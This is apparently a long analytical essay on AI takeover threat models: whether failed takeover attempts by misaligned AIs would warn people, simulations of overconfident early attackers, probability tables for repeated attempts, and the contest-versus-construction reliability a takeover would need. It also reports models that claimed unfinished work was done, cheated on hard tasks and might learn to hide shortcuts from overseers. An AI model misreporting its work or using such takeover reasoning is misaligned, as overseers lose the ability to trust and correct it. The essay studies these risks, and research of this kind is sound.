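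In the difference form, the AI's chance of success depends heavily on how the gap in competence changes before its next attempt. Suppose again that the AI is 2 points behind the defenders and the noise term is 4, so that an immediate attempt has a 38% chance. If the AI gains one point on them every month, its chance after four months is 62%. If the failed attempt alarms people and they pull ahead by one point a month instead, its chance falls to 18%.

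The commenter who began this discussion was very sceptical that a failed takeover would prevent later ones for long. Companies would still want to build more capable systems, and if nobody had recognised the failure as an attempted takeover, they would have no particular reason to change how they built them. Another reader similarly argued that if the Ardennes had stopped the German advance in 1940, the army would still have been on the border, free to attack somewhere else.

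## The view that what counts is who can fail and try again

Two equally inexperienced opponents can face very different risks if one can survive more losses than the other. A poker player who bets a few chips at a time can lose dozens of hands and improve along the way, while one who keeps betting everything will eventually go broke, which mathematicians call gambler's ruin. A *one-try problem* is a task in which a serious enough failure rules out another attempt.

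Yudkowsky thinks humanity gets only one try at building superintelligence, since a superintelligence with the wrong aims would kill the people who could have learned from the mistake. Others think the AI is closer to having only one try at a takeover, because people can shut down a system they catch, study what it did and prepare for the next one. Each view could be right about a different period, since people would learn from a weak system's failed rebellion but not from a strong system's successful one. The two camps mostly disagree about how much people will have learned before the strong systems arrive.

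### Learning something and learning enough

Yudkowsky published *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* in May 2026, after years of arguing with other AI safety researchers about whether humanity gets only one try. He claims that people can learn a great deal beforehand and still fail, and he complains that others take "only one try" to mean that nobody can learn anything first.

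Yudkowsky's example is the Mars Observer. He thinks the mission would have failed much sooner without the lessons of earlier probes, but those lessons weren't enough to get a specially built new probe into orbit.

Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from Viking 1, the lander that NASA lost through its own software update. A repair mechanism makes an irretrievable mistake less likely, but a fault in the mechanism itself brings back the original problem. He thinks the same of schemes for controlling superintelligence, such as building several so that the others will stop any that rebels. If such a scheme fails, even a good one, nobody will be able to try another.

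He also warns against confusing a project with its parts. A new shoe company can redesign its shoes many times, but its founders usually get one chance to make the company succeed before the money runs out. People could likewise survive hundreds of small AI failures and still have only one try at the whole project.

Yudkowsky argues that developers can't avoid the problem by testing their methods on weaker AIs, because a safe test can't reproduce a situation in which the AI could win. A weak system that reasons correctly will see that rebellion would fail, so it may behave well whatever its aims are. He compares such testing to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, a test that a patient thief would pass by returning the money.

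A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay adds that engineers can test a rocket with a dummy that has the mass of a human body because the rocket behaves the same either way. An AI may be able to tell a test from real work and act differently in each. It could also change its mind without any deception, because months of running a research programme alongside thousands of copies of itself would expose it to ideas and arguments that never came up in a test.

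Another commenter imagines someone who fears that a new nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. Testing weapons with a tenth and then a fifth of its power wouldn't show that the full-sized one was safe. This is a good analogy if AI becomes dangerous at a threshold, but people can learn much more from smaller tests if the danger grows gradually. A third commenter cites the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's view that nothing is truly unique, so people can usually learn something from similar cases. On that view, anyone who claims that one future step will differ completely from all earlier steps needs to give a reason.

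Yudkowsky's examples show that careful people sometimes learn too little, but they can't show how much AI researchers will learn. Several people made this point in the discussion, including some who share much of his worry. Careful people also sometimes learn enough, as when the Apollo programme landed people on the moon at the first attempt.

The Chernobyl disaster may also show that an institution can fail even when somebody has learned how the failure could happen. Yudkowsky mentions that the reactor's designers had a real theory of why it wouldn't explode. According to a commenter on the essay, at least two people had also worked out in classified reports how it could explode, under the conditions in which it later did. The commenter says the authorities thought the technical fix too expensive and told operators to avoid those conditions, but the control room didn't display the figure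 operators needed to see how close they were.

### The case for learning in advance

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, replies to an earlier list of Yudkowsky's arguments. Christiano agrees that people must get alignment (giving AI systems the aims their developers intend) right on the first try that counts, but he expects them to learn a lot about it beforehand through ordinary experiments. Researchers can study small-scale models of the failures they fear, including AIs that behave better in order to deceive their overseers, and look for remedies before lives depend on them.

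Christiano also doubts that there will be a single leap from weak systems to lethal ones. Developers train AI continuously as its abilities grow, so each system should differ only moderately from the last. He doesn't expect systems to hide their abilities for long either, because training favours those that do impressive things. By the time an AI can design a devastating new technology, people will have seen earlier AIs do something slightly less impressive.

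Christiano concedes that nothing forces developers to learn these lessons. Engineers usually fix a problem because their product won't work until they do, but a company can sell useful AI without having solved alignment. He concludes that having only one critical try makes the problem much harder for institutions, though not so much harder for scientists.

Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, gave a similar view in the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay. He thinks each new level of AI ability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, so there will be several critical tries. People can reduce the chance at each level by using weaker AIs to study alignment, strengthen the world's defences and do useful research. How much this helps depends on how long they have, how well they use the time, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. The tries end when a catastrophe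 happens or when people can hand the problem to AIs that will manage it properly.

Having several critical tries raises the total risk if the risk of each one stays the same. The commenter who gave developers a two-thirds chance of getting a single critical try right thinks present plans have an 80% or 90% chance of failure, partly because companies are racing each other. To lower the risk, the commenter suggests that developers could run realistic tests that the AI can't recognise as tests, so that the real event is no longer the first of its kind. They could also add layers of monitoring and reward AIs for cooperating, so that a mistake is no longer fatal.

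Carlsmith thinks that having only one try is often harmless. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water can't learn from the mistake if it contains a deadly poison, but almost nobody worries about this. Having one try is frightening only if failure is fairly likely and people can't learn enough in safer settings to prevent it. He thinks both may be true of AI, but that having one try doesn't establish either.

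### How many AIs would have to rebel

Carlsmith also asks whether humanity must ever face such a try. In the most familiar story, a single AI becomes able to defeat everyone, and human survival depends on whether it chooses to do so. He calls this ability a unilateral advantage and thinks people should try to prevent any AI from getting it. If the rest of the world, including its other AIs, can still stop any single system, an AI that rebels alone will lose and people can learn from the attempt.

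But people may need AIs to provide that protection. Defending a network against a superintelligent hacker, for example, might take another superintelligence, which could then join the attacker. Carlsmith distinguishes three other kinds of decisive advantage that a group of AIs might have.

| Kind of advantage | What would defeat humanity | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI rebels | Keep every AI weaker than the rest of the world combined |
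| Coordination | Several AIs agree to rebel together | Rely less on AIs to restrain AIs, and stop them from communicating secretly |
| Short-term correlation | Many AIs seize power at about the same time without agreeing to | Very hard to prevent while AIs are in use everywhere |
| Long-term correlation | Many AIs seize power without agreeing to, over a long period | Catch and correct each one before the next |

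These distinctions affect how many failures people can survive. If one AI escapes from its developers and a second escapes in another country six months later, people may have regained full control by then. If the second escapes within days, they may lose to both.

A failed rebellion could also set off others. Carlsmith suggests that AIs that see another AI rebel might join in to share the spoils, or because they expect people to tighten control over all AIs after defeating the rebel. The same event could therefore both warn people and prompt other AIs to attack. If few AIs have dangerous aims when it happens, the rebellion is useful evidence, but if most do, people may learn about the danger too late to act on it.

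### Clumsy attackers may go first

A *warning shot* is a failed or limited harmful act by an AI that alerts people to the danger. titotal, who expects early AGIs to be full of flaws, argues that warning shots are very likely if many AIs want to take over, because the most overconfident one will attack first. titotal names this idea after Leeroy Jenkins, a player in a well-known video of an online game who charges at the monsters while his team is still planning and gets everyone killed.

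titotal built a simple simulation to illustrate the argument. A thousand AIs secretly want to take over, and each would really need ten years of preparation to have a good chance. Each makes its own estimate of the time it needs. The estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years, so about two-thirds of the AIs guess between eight and twelve years. But the first attack comes from whichever AI has the lowest estimate. When titotal ran the simulation many times, the first attack most often came after about four years. With only ten AIs it came after about seven and a half, and only with three was there a decent chance that the first attacker would be properly prepared.

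In another version, AIs appear one after another over five years, and later ones need less preparation and judge more accurately how much they need. Half of the first attacks came within 1.7 years, and the typical one was more than seven years too early. titotal could make the AIs win by spreading their arrival over fifty years and having the earliest ones believe, correctly, that they needed about a century to prepare. Those early AIs were still preparing when much more capable ones arrived that needed only a year.

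These results depend on each AI making a separate mistake. A thousand copies of the same model would probably make nearly the same estimate, so they would behave more like one AI than a thousand. AIs that different companies trained in similar ways on similar text might also share their errors. The simulations also cover only timing, and leave out the chance that an early attack fails or that people notice it. An AI that attacks after four years when it needed to wait ten might fail so quietly that its developers mistake the attempt for a software fault.

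titotal also considers an AI that waits until it is almost certain of victory. Some might do this, but titotal doubts that all of them would, since an AI that waits too long may lose its chance to a newer system or to people who discover its plans. An AI that knows it is mediocre might even have more reason to hurry.

### Whether people would stay alert

titotal expects people to react strongly to a warning shot, perhaps more strongly than the damage deserves. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and led to two decades of stricter airport security. The Chernobyl disaster slowed the growth of nuclear power for decades, although titotal describes its death toll as surprisingly low. titotal therefore finds it absurd to suppose that people would carry on as usual after surviving several attempts to conquer the world.

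But a lasting response can still be narrow. After a man tried to blow up an aircraft with explosives hidden in his shoes, airports made passengers take theirs off, but another attacker could hide explosives somewhere else. Similarly, an AI company that closed only the gap through which its system escaped would have learned something from the failure, but it would not be protected against a system that tried another way out.

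Christiano is optimistic about what researchers can learn but less confident than titotal about institutions. In 2019 he gave humanity about even odds of rising to a new challenge with very high stakes, and the COVID-19 pandemic lowered his confidence. He thinks there is a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way even if everyone agreed that powerful AI was dangerous. Persuading countries not to build it would also take a kind of cooperation that has often failed when the danger was clearer and the temptation to cheat was smaller.

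One reader of Yudkowsky's essay describes how a series of failures might even make people less careful. The first attempts might be so ridiculous that the AIs never get out of the company's computers, and the company might cover them up. Later AIs might escape, but people would shut them down before anyone died. The companies would call this a cybersecurity problem, spend money on it and appear to have solved it. The failed takeovers would then seem like evidence that misaligned AIs can't do much harm, until a better attempt succeeded. titotal accepts that feeble attacks might give people a false sense of security, but only if there were few of them. If each attack were a little stronger than the last, titotal thinks people would understand what was happening.

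The reader who imagined these cover-ups thought that dozens of deaths would probably cause alarm, but that people would probably ignore a failure that killed nobody. Even a company that fully understood the failure might not stop. Another reader asked whether tools for examining an AI's internal workings could reduce the danger by catching a system that was secretly plotting. Someone replied that the company would detect the plotting and carry on, because otherwise a competitor would catch up. The AI incidents of 2026 are some evidence about how companies behave.

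### Twenty attempts

Suppose that each takeover attempt has a 5% chance of success and people survive every failure. If the attempts are independent and nobody learns anything, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If an attack has a 5% chance of working each time, AIs that can try it twenty times will more likely than not succeed at least once. But if people learn enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance of working, the chances run 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, and the chance of any success in twenty attempts is only about 10%. Most of that risk comes from the first few attempts.

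The table shows what happens at other rates of learning, starting from 5% each time.

| Effect of each failure on the next attempt's chance | At least one success in 5 attempts | At least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Halves it | 9% | 10% |
| Lowers it by a tenth | 19% | 36% |
| Leaves it unchanged | 23% | 64% |
| Raises it by a tenth | 27% | 96% |

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay guessed that AIs would get between 10 and 1,000 tries at taking over. Suppose the first try has a 5% chance of success. If each failure halves the next attempt's chance, the number of tries hardly matters, because the total chance never rises above about 10%. If each failure lowers the chance by a tenth, even endless attempts add up to only about 40%. But if failures leave the chance unchanged or raise it, some attempt will almost certainly succeed eventually.

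The chance might rise because AIs can learn too. People will have shut down the system that failed, but AI developers train their systems on published text, so later ones may read news reports, technical investigations and court records about the failure. Defenders need to share such details so that other defenders can prepare. An AI that failed without anyone noticing, and is still running on a rented computer, could learn from its own mistake.

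Suppose the defenders' lessons from a failed attempt would, on their own, halve the next attempt's chance of success, while the AI's would multiply it by 1.8. Together they multiply it by 0.9, and the total chance over twenty attempts is 36%. If the AI's lessons doubled the chance instead, the two effects would cancel out and the total would return to 64%. People who expect failures to protect humanity and people who expect them to train its attackers may therefore disagree only about these two numbers, which nobody has measured.

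Defenders have some ways to learn that AIs lack. They may have a saved copy of the rebel AI, so they can put it back in the same situation hundreds of times and try different safeguards. They can also keep their best discoveries secret. But they can learn only from failures they notice. If they notice half of them, and each one they notice halves the next attempt's chance of success, the AI's total chance of success rises from 10% to about 18%.

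The 5% figure may also be misleading. It could mean that about one attempt in twenty would succeed. But it could also mean that there is a 5% chance that human institutions have some weakness any such AI could exploit. All the attempts would then succeed or all would fail, so twenty attempts would together have the same 5% chance of success as one. Real attempts would probably fall somewhere between the two, because different AIs would face many of the same institutions.

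These calculations also assume that every AI is equally capable, but later ones will probably be stronger. Suppose progress doubles an attempt's chance of success each year, apart from anything the AIs learn from earlier failures. If one attempt fails each year and people learn enough from it to halve the next one's chance, the chance stays at 5%. If four attempts fail in the first year and each failure halves the chance, it falls to about 0.6% by the start of the second year. Early and frequent failures therefore help the defenders most, provided the defenders notice them and act before stronger systems arrive.

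## How much of a takeover is a contest and how much is construction

A takeover attempt can fail even when nobody opposes it, so its chances of success depend on what the AI has to do to take and keep control.

Part of a takeover is a contest, in which the AI has to outwit a security team, win over officials or defeat an army. For this it only has to be more competent than its opponents. The rest is construction, which here includes both building and running things such as power stations, chip factories, warehouses and the machines that repair other machines. This work has to be done reliably however competent the defenders are, because a turbine with a badly fitted bearing will fail even if nobody opposes the AI. People who describe a takeover as twenty steps that must all succeed could therefore be right about construction, while those who say the AI only has to make fewer mistakes than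 the other side could be right about the contest.

Contests and construction also differ in how much feedback they give. A factory's owners find out within days or weeks whether its products work, so an AI could learn to run a factory through ordinary commercial work. It can't learn to defeat a government that way. An AI attempting a takeover would therefore have had the most practice at construction, which demands the most reliability.

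Many jobs are a mixture. Buying steel is construction if the supplier is honest, and partly a contest if the supplier cheats.

### Could a sloppy AI equip an army?

A 2026 exchange under *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, centred on this mixture of contest and construction. The post's author had used AI systems on long, difficult projects and found that they often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. The author calls this "apparent-success-seeking" because the systems act as if their goal were to look successful. This behaviour was worst on work that is hard to check, and the author fears it will spoil AI safety research, much of which people may soon have to leave to AIs.

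A commenter asked why the same sloppiness wouldn't spoil any complicated plan to take over the world. The commenter noted that Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, kept up an elaborate deception for years but failed because the product never worked. The commenter expected AI abilities to stay uneven, so that a system could be far better than people at tasks with a clear right answer and still worse at many others.

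Someone who appears to be the post's author replied that it depends on why the work is sloppy. An AI might lack the skill to do better, or it might have the skill but be aiming at something else, such as a good score. Present systems are somewhere in between. But the takeover the author had in mind involves AIs that can run all the research and manufacturing for a robot army much stronger than the conventional armies of early 2026. Such AIs couldn't be sloppy in any sense that mattered. They might still produce poor safety research, because people can see whether a robot army works but can't easily tell whether a theory of alignment is right. The author thought the danger from sloppy safety research would come earlier and the danger of takeover later.

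The commenter wasn't persuaded, and argued that if the problem remained unsolved, AIs would probably fail at basic military procurement, let alone at equipping a robot army. Buying for an army involves many judgements that are hard to check, and other people's AIs would be trying to swindle the buyer. A purchasing system that aimed mainly to appear successful could wreck the plan even if none of the AIs involved intended to steal the money.

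The two agree that an AI able to run a whole arms industry would be dangerous, but they disagree about whether AIs will get that good while they still tend to fake success. The author's argument is strongest for the parts of an industry that produce something measurable, such as electricity or working engines. It is weaker for an army as a whole, which nobody can fully check in peacetime. For example, an inspector visiting the Maginot Line in 1939 would have found the forts in order, but France was defeated the next year.

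But the commenter may be setting too high a standard for procurement. Human armies have always bought some bad equipment and paid some corrupt suppliers, and they have won wars anyway because their enemies did the same. Above some minimum, the quality of an army's equipment matters only relative to the enemy's. The electricity supply for the AI's computers is different, because the computers stop when it fails, whatever the state of the enemy's power stations.

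### Multiplying the contest by the construction

A simple model combines the two kinds of work. Suppose an AI is strong enough to win the contest 73% of the time, which is what the difference form gives for an advantage of 1. Suppose it must also complete twenty construction steps, each of them 95% reliable. Its overall chance is

0.73 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 26%

If each step is 99% reliable, the chance is 60%. The table also shows results for other chances of winning the contest, and for a case in which the AI notices every failed step and retries it once with the same chance of success.

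| Chance of winning the contest | Steps 95% reliable | Steps 99% reliable | Steps 95% reliable, failures caught and retried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 41% | 48% |
| 73% | 26% | 60% | 70% |
| 88% | 32% | 72% | 84% |
| 100% | 36% | 82% | 95% |

If each step is 95% reliable, even an AI that nobody could beat would fail almost two-thirds of the time. At that reliability, making an AI better at building more than doubles its chances, while making it better at fighting hardly helps. The contest matters far more when the steps are reliable. Whether relative competence is enough therefore depends partly on which column of the table applies.

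How reliable an AI must be to take over can depend on whether it fights or builds first. An AI that wins the contest before it has to build anything can spend months repairing a faulty factory, provided that its existing computers and power supply last that long. Failures would then do little more than delay it. An AI that has to build in secret before it fights gets fewer chances, because suppliers, workers and perhaps firefighters may ask questions when a factory fails. The multiplication also treats the contest and the construction as independent, although a more capable AI would probably be better at both.

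### How reliable AIs are on long tasks

The last column assumes that the AI catches its own mistakes, but evidence from early 2026 gives this assumption little support. The Redwood Research post mostly describes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one case, the author asked an AI to set up some new computers with an existing script. The script failed and printed errors, but the AI reported that the task was done. When the author later found that the machines didn't work and asked about it, the AI already knew that the script had failed.

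Asking a second AI to review the work helped, but the first AI's account of its success often misled the reviewer. On one set of very hard tasks, the author saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time. Checks the author designed for particular faults removed about 80% of one problem and about 50% of a related one.

An AI running a takeover would depend on reports from many other AIs, probably including copies of itself. If those reports had the same faults, the AI could be misled into thinking failed operations had succeeded. The systems usually admitted their failures when asked directly, though, so the AI could learn a good deal by asking the right questions. These observations come from one heavy user, who deliberately gave the models work near the limit of their abilities. That user thought it about 70% likely that these faults would be much reduced within a year on work of that kind,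 but very likely that something similar would persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what counts as a good answer.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, makes broader measurements. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI on the same tasks, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, since the AI usually finishes them much faster than a person would.

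METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. This missing measurement matters because construction depends on that kind of reliability. An AI that completes each of twenty steps 80% of the time completes all of them about 1% of the time. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow along a similar trend, but we cannot infer the current 99% horizon from the growth rate alone.

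METR's results also suggest that trying again would help with only some failures. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, for an overall success rate of 50%. If failures were pure chance, a second try at every failed task would raise that to 75%. With the pattern METR found, a second try would raise it only to about 58%, and unlimited tries would never raise it above 67%. An AI that doesn't know how to do something will keep failing at it, so if a takeover plan includes such a step, the AI needs a different way to achieve the same result.

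METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 take a person eight hours or longer. In March METR (2026) reported that results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models neared the top of the collection, and that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent 50% time horizons by up to 20%. Since May it has warned that measured time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable.

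The larger problem with applying these results to factories is that each task comes with full instructions and an automatic test of success. METR found that AI performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole of the work instead. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) estimated that horizons for tasks that require looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models have poor vision. Physical work is harder still. For making coffee in a real kitchen, the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, was about two minutes.

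### Six days to write a paper

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on work that a program can't grade. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors to produce a paper worth publishing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

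The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' failures resemble the poor handling of setbacks that people expect from an early AI. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, rejected all of them within fourteen hours, and spent the remaining time writing up why the problem couldn't be solved. Neither started again, though both had plenty of time. An AI reviewer never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that human graders later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats. They also left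 more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent its whole budget in just over two days, but its paper had much the same faults.

Revising a plan and allocating resources are part of strategic competence, so these results count against an AI in the contest as well as in construction. The reviewers kept pointing out failures, but the agents did not respond well to them, so in the earlier formula, c was fairly high and r was low.

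One result is more encouraging for an AI attempting a takeover. Helper agents misreported their results five times, and the agent in charge, which was told to double-check them, caught every case. Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant cheating, whereas the Redwood author did.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they had their own answers to the same questions. The agents had to hand in a paper and had no option to report failure. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. They also note that a similar agent had built and published an iPhone app without help, which suggests that the trouble is specific to open-ended work. It isn't obvious whether running a chip factory is more like building an app or doing open-ended research. Keeping a production line going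 is mostly engineering, while working out why a new process yields so few good chips can be open-ended research.

### Checkable and uncheckable work by November

Later results show the same division at a higher level. METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The models did badly on judgement tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical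 arguments.

Earlier that month, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its former pace, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times and its warning that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real gain.

OpenAI's internal figures fit the division less neatly. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring the training of a model but only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs a finished model. That code is surely easier to test than most work, yet TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents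 now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives a success rate of 69% for communication, where quality is a matter of opinion. A task can still be hard for an AI when an automatic check makes it easier to train on. The rate for communication may also be higher because people forgive a clumsy memo more readily than a broken program.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that part of the rise may reflect which tasks its researchers chose to delegate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses the same company's data to argue that test results overstate AI's abilities. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. OpenAI's caution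 also applies to his comparison.

Even the best of these figures is far below the 95% that gave an AI a 26% chance in the combined model. But an AI doesn't have to do a four-hour job perfectly on the first attempt. Engineers reach very high reliability by breaking work into small pieces and testing each one, and an AI could do the same wherever the pieces can be tested.

### If people build it and hand it over

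An AI might not have to build much to take over. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, claims that people will willingly put AI in charge of the economy and infrastructure because doing so is profitable. The essay compares two hypothetical investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One has a team that studies each recommendation before acting on it, and the other simply follows the AI. If the AI is better than human traders, the second firm makes many more trades and much more money. Companies also tend to switch to the best system available, so the first system able to threaten humanity will probably already run a great deal.

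In the combined model, a handover leaves the AI fewer steps to complete. If people complete fifteen of the twenty steps and the AI must do the last five at 95% reliability each, its overall chance rises from 26% to 57%. If people do all twenty, its chance is 73%, because only the contest is left. People also complete the steps they take over more reliably, since a company that finds a fault in its new factory can fix it openly.

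If companies correct an AI's mistakes about machinery but not about geopolitics, as titotal expects, they will remove the flaws that make construction fail and leave the ones that matter in a contest. The Redwood author suspects that companies may also give AIs practice at deceiving their overseers. To cure sloppiness, companies may train AIs on real work over long periods, and an AI that scores better whenever nobody discovers its shortcuts could learn from that feedback to hide them.

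Handing infrastructure to an AI can also give the defenders a construction problem, because they can't take back a power grid unless they can run it without the AI. If a government must restart ten essential services by hand and each works 95% of the time, the chance that all ten work is about 60%. One failed service wouldn't lose the struggle, but the expected damage would make officials hesitate. The MIRI author describes a hospital that saves two hundred patients a week with AI and saved one hundred before. Once people are used to two hundred, switching the system off means letting a hundred more people die each week. In 1931 the American government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes to honour Thomas Edison, but dropped the idea after critics pointed out the harm it would do.

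The essay is about superintelligence, and its argument is less convincing for the unreliable systems that might come first. As the commenter on the Redwood post noticed, AIs that still do many hard-to-check jobs worse than people won't be running everything. Companies test what they buy, at least where failures are obvious. They are more likely to be fooled where failures are hidden, and might give an AI work it can't do. The resulting breakdowns would happen in peacetime, at the companies' expense.

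People would also probably hand decisions over to AI well before physical labour. An AI might schedule a power station's maintenance and order its parts while human crews still changed the filters and climbed the pylons. If it then turned on humanity, it would have to replace those crews or keep them working by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Each of those ways of keeping them working is a contest with people who can stop.

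## Whether practice short of real conflict builds strategic judgement

An AI that had to bribe or frighten power-station crews into staying at work would be doing it for the first time. But it might already have spent years persuading customers, predicting elections and playing war games against other AIs, and the people opposing it would have had some similar practice. The more this practice carries over to a real conflict, the better tested each side's judgement would be.

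Military planners have faced the same question about nuclear war for eighty years, because they have had to plan for it even though no two countries have ever used nuclear weapons against each other.

### A war nobody has fought

Alain Enthoven, a young economist from the RAND Corporation, a research institute set up by the Air Force, ran the Pentagon's Office of Systems Analysis in the 1960s. *Politically unthinkable?* (Michaels, 2024) reports that when an Air Force officer doubted his advice on nuclear war planning, Enthoven replied, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." *The Whizziest Kid*, a Time profile from the early 1960s, reports that he and his colleagues often regarded the officers' "experience" as another word for emotion.

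Neither the general nor Enthoven had relevant experience. Wilson's *Military Wisdom and Nuclear Weapons* quotes a 1965 passage in which Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, argued that nuclear war was too unlike past experience for history to be much of a guide. Many doctrines therefore had to rest on abstract reasoning.

Reasoning did expose some mistakes without a war. Dan Wang, in *The Logic of Nuclear Exchange and the Refinement of American Deterrence Strategy*, describes how the American army, navy and air force each made their own nuclear plans until 1960, and how these plans clashed. Several services might send warheads to the same target, one service's explosion could wipe out another's attacking force, and the navy planned some strikes for fifteen days after a war began.

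Scientists could also test the weapons themselves. Countries have set off more than 2,400 nuclear explosions, nearly all of them tests. In 1954 the American test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons when its designers had expected five or six, so they learned that their calculations were wrong.

No test could show how Soviet leaders would behave in a war, so American policy on limiting nuclear attacks swung back and forth for years. In 1962 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, publicly adopted a policy called counterforce. American missiles would hit only military sites at first, and the threat of destroying cities later would give Soviet leaders a reason to surrender. Critics objected that Soviet commanders watching missiles approach could not know that the attack was limited.

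Michaels thinks strategists have more evidence than Enthoven's remark implies. Nuclear powers have been through the Korean War, the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Kargil War between India and Pakistan, the war in Ukraine and many other conflicts, and none of their leaders has decided to use nuclear weapons since 1945. Nuclear war scenarios usually begin after a leader has made that decision, so they leave out the step for which there is the most historical evidence.

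That evidence is hard to interpret, though. President Kennedy thought the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban crisis was between one in three and even, but the peaceful outcome doesn't show whether he was right. Advocates of a larger American arsenal cite the Cuban and Kargil crises as proof that more weapons give a country leverage. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) examines the same crises using declassified documents and concludes that the leaders responsible for nuclear decisions did not feel that superiority gave them leverage. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* lists several rival explanations for the absence of war between great powers since 1945. Its author suspects that nuclear deterrence made an enormous difference, but admits to having no proof.

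A simple calculation shows how little the long peace can teach. If the chance of nuclear war is p each year, the chance of eighty years without one is

(1 − p)⁸⁰

If the risk of nuclear war is the same every year, the chance of eighty years without one is about 0.02% at a yearly risk of 10%, 9% at 3%, 45% at 1%, and 92% at 0.1%. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their weapons. They built many more, and the war didn't come, so his forecast was wrong. But eighty years without nuclear war are only about twice as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1% as at 1%, so they are weak evidence for the lower figure, even though the higher one is ten times as large. Defenders against a misaligned AI have a far shorter record to learn from.

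### Forecasts that somebody checks

Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average, their predictions were little better than chance and worse than those of simple rules, such as assuming that present trends would continue. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that experience in an irregular environment teaches little.

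His later research was more encouraging. As *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) recounts, forecasting skill varies widely, people can improve it with training, and a few "superforecasters" consistently outperform others. One reason is that forecasting contests give people feedback that commentators rarely get. A commentator who says that war is "a real possibility" can claim to have been right whatever happens, while a contest asks for a number and scores it. The usual measure is the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no question is

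(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

Even with scores, forecasters need many questions before they can see their mistakes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to events that happen 60% of the time. After 20 such forecasts, luck typically moves the observed rate by about 11 percentage points, enough to hide the 10-point error. After 400, luck moves it by only about 2.5 points, and the error is obvious. A general or a minister might take years to collect 400 outcomes on one kind of question, but an AI can go through thousands in training.

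Developers can now train language models by rewarding forecasts that match actual outcomes, without anyone writing out the correct reasoning. The questions must concern events that happened after the model's training text was written, since that text may otherwise contain the answers.

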